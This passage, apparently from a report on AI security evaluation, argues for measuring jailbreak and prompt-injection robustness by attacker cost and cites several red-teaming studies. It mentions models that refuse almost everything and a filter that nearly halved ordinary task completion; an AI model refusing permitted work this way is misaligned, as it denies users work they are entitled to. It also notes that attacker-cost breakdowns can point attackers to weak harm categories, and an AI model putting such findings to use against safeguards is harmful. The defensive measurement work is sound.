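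Attacks also improve, and recalculating prices doesn't account for that. A request that took 200 calls last year may take 20 with a better attacker model. Testers therefore need to repeat the test when the model or its safeguards change, and when a much stronger attack is published. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI plans to update its results as new models appear and to revise its set of attacks periodically.

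Human effort is harder to log than calls, but rough figures are useful when the differences are large. An estimate off by a factor of two would still distinguish the 10-minute jailbreak from the seven-hour one in the AI Security Institute's tests. Testers who can't estimate the hours could report a range, such as under an hour, up to a day, up to a week, or longer.

An easy first step would be for researchers who propose a defense to report how long they spent trying to break it by hand, whether an afternoon or a month. Nasr and colleagues recommend that they make this attempt, since they are often best placed to find the defense's weaknesses.

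One drawback of publishing attacker costs, especially in detailed breakdowns, is that they could show attackers where to look. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the compute needed to break a single model varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm. Developers need to know which category takes the least compute to break, but that information would also help attackers.

Testers can limit the risk by publishing costs without the prompts and giving the developer time to fix the weaknesses that are cheapest to exploit first. *AI Security Leaderboard* includes shortened examples of harmful responses, while FAR.AI sent the full versions privately to the affected companies. Secrecy also carries risk, because an attacker can often discover that a model is weak for less than $100, while a hospital or school choosing a model is unlikely to run such a search. Nasr and colleagues similarly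 defend publishing their methods by arguing that, without strong public tests, people may build defenses that only appear robust.

Developers could also game a cost target. Doubling the price of a model doubles an attacker's bill without making the model safer. A developer could also block the exact prompts in a public test, or report an average cost that includes some very expensive attacks. If a template costs $2 per success and a gradient-based attack costs $100, the average is $51, but a sensible attacker pays $2. The headline figure should therefore be the dollar cost of the cheapest attack that works, along with the number of calls it takes.

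A model that refuses almost everything would also score well on attacker cost, so reports of that cost should include the effect on legitimate users. PIGuard, the most resistant filter in the prompt injection tests, nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed. *TRACE* reports that its defense against multi-turn jailbreaks increased attacker effort, and that the defended model complied with 93.3% of harmless requests in tests for excessive refusal.

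Developers have less room to game a cost target if they set it before they see the results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that scores on Anthropic's biological tests keep rising without it being clear what score would have crossed the next risk threshold. A cost target chosen after the test would have the same flaw. Outside testers can also keep some attacks private and replace them regularly, so a developer can't train against the whole test. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating even their own automated attacks as a target, because a defense trained to stop those attacks can still fail against a human attacker.
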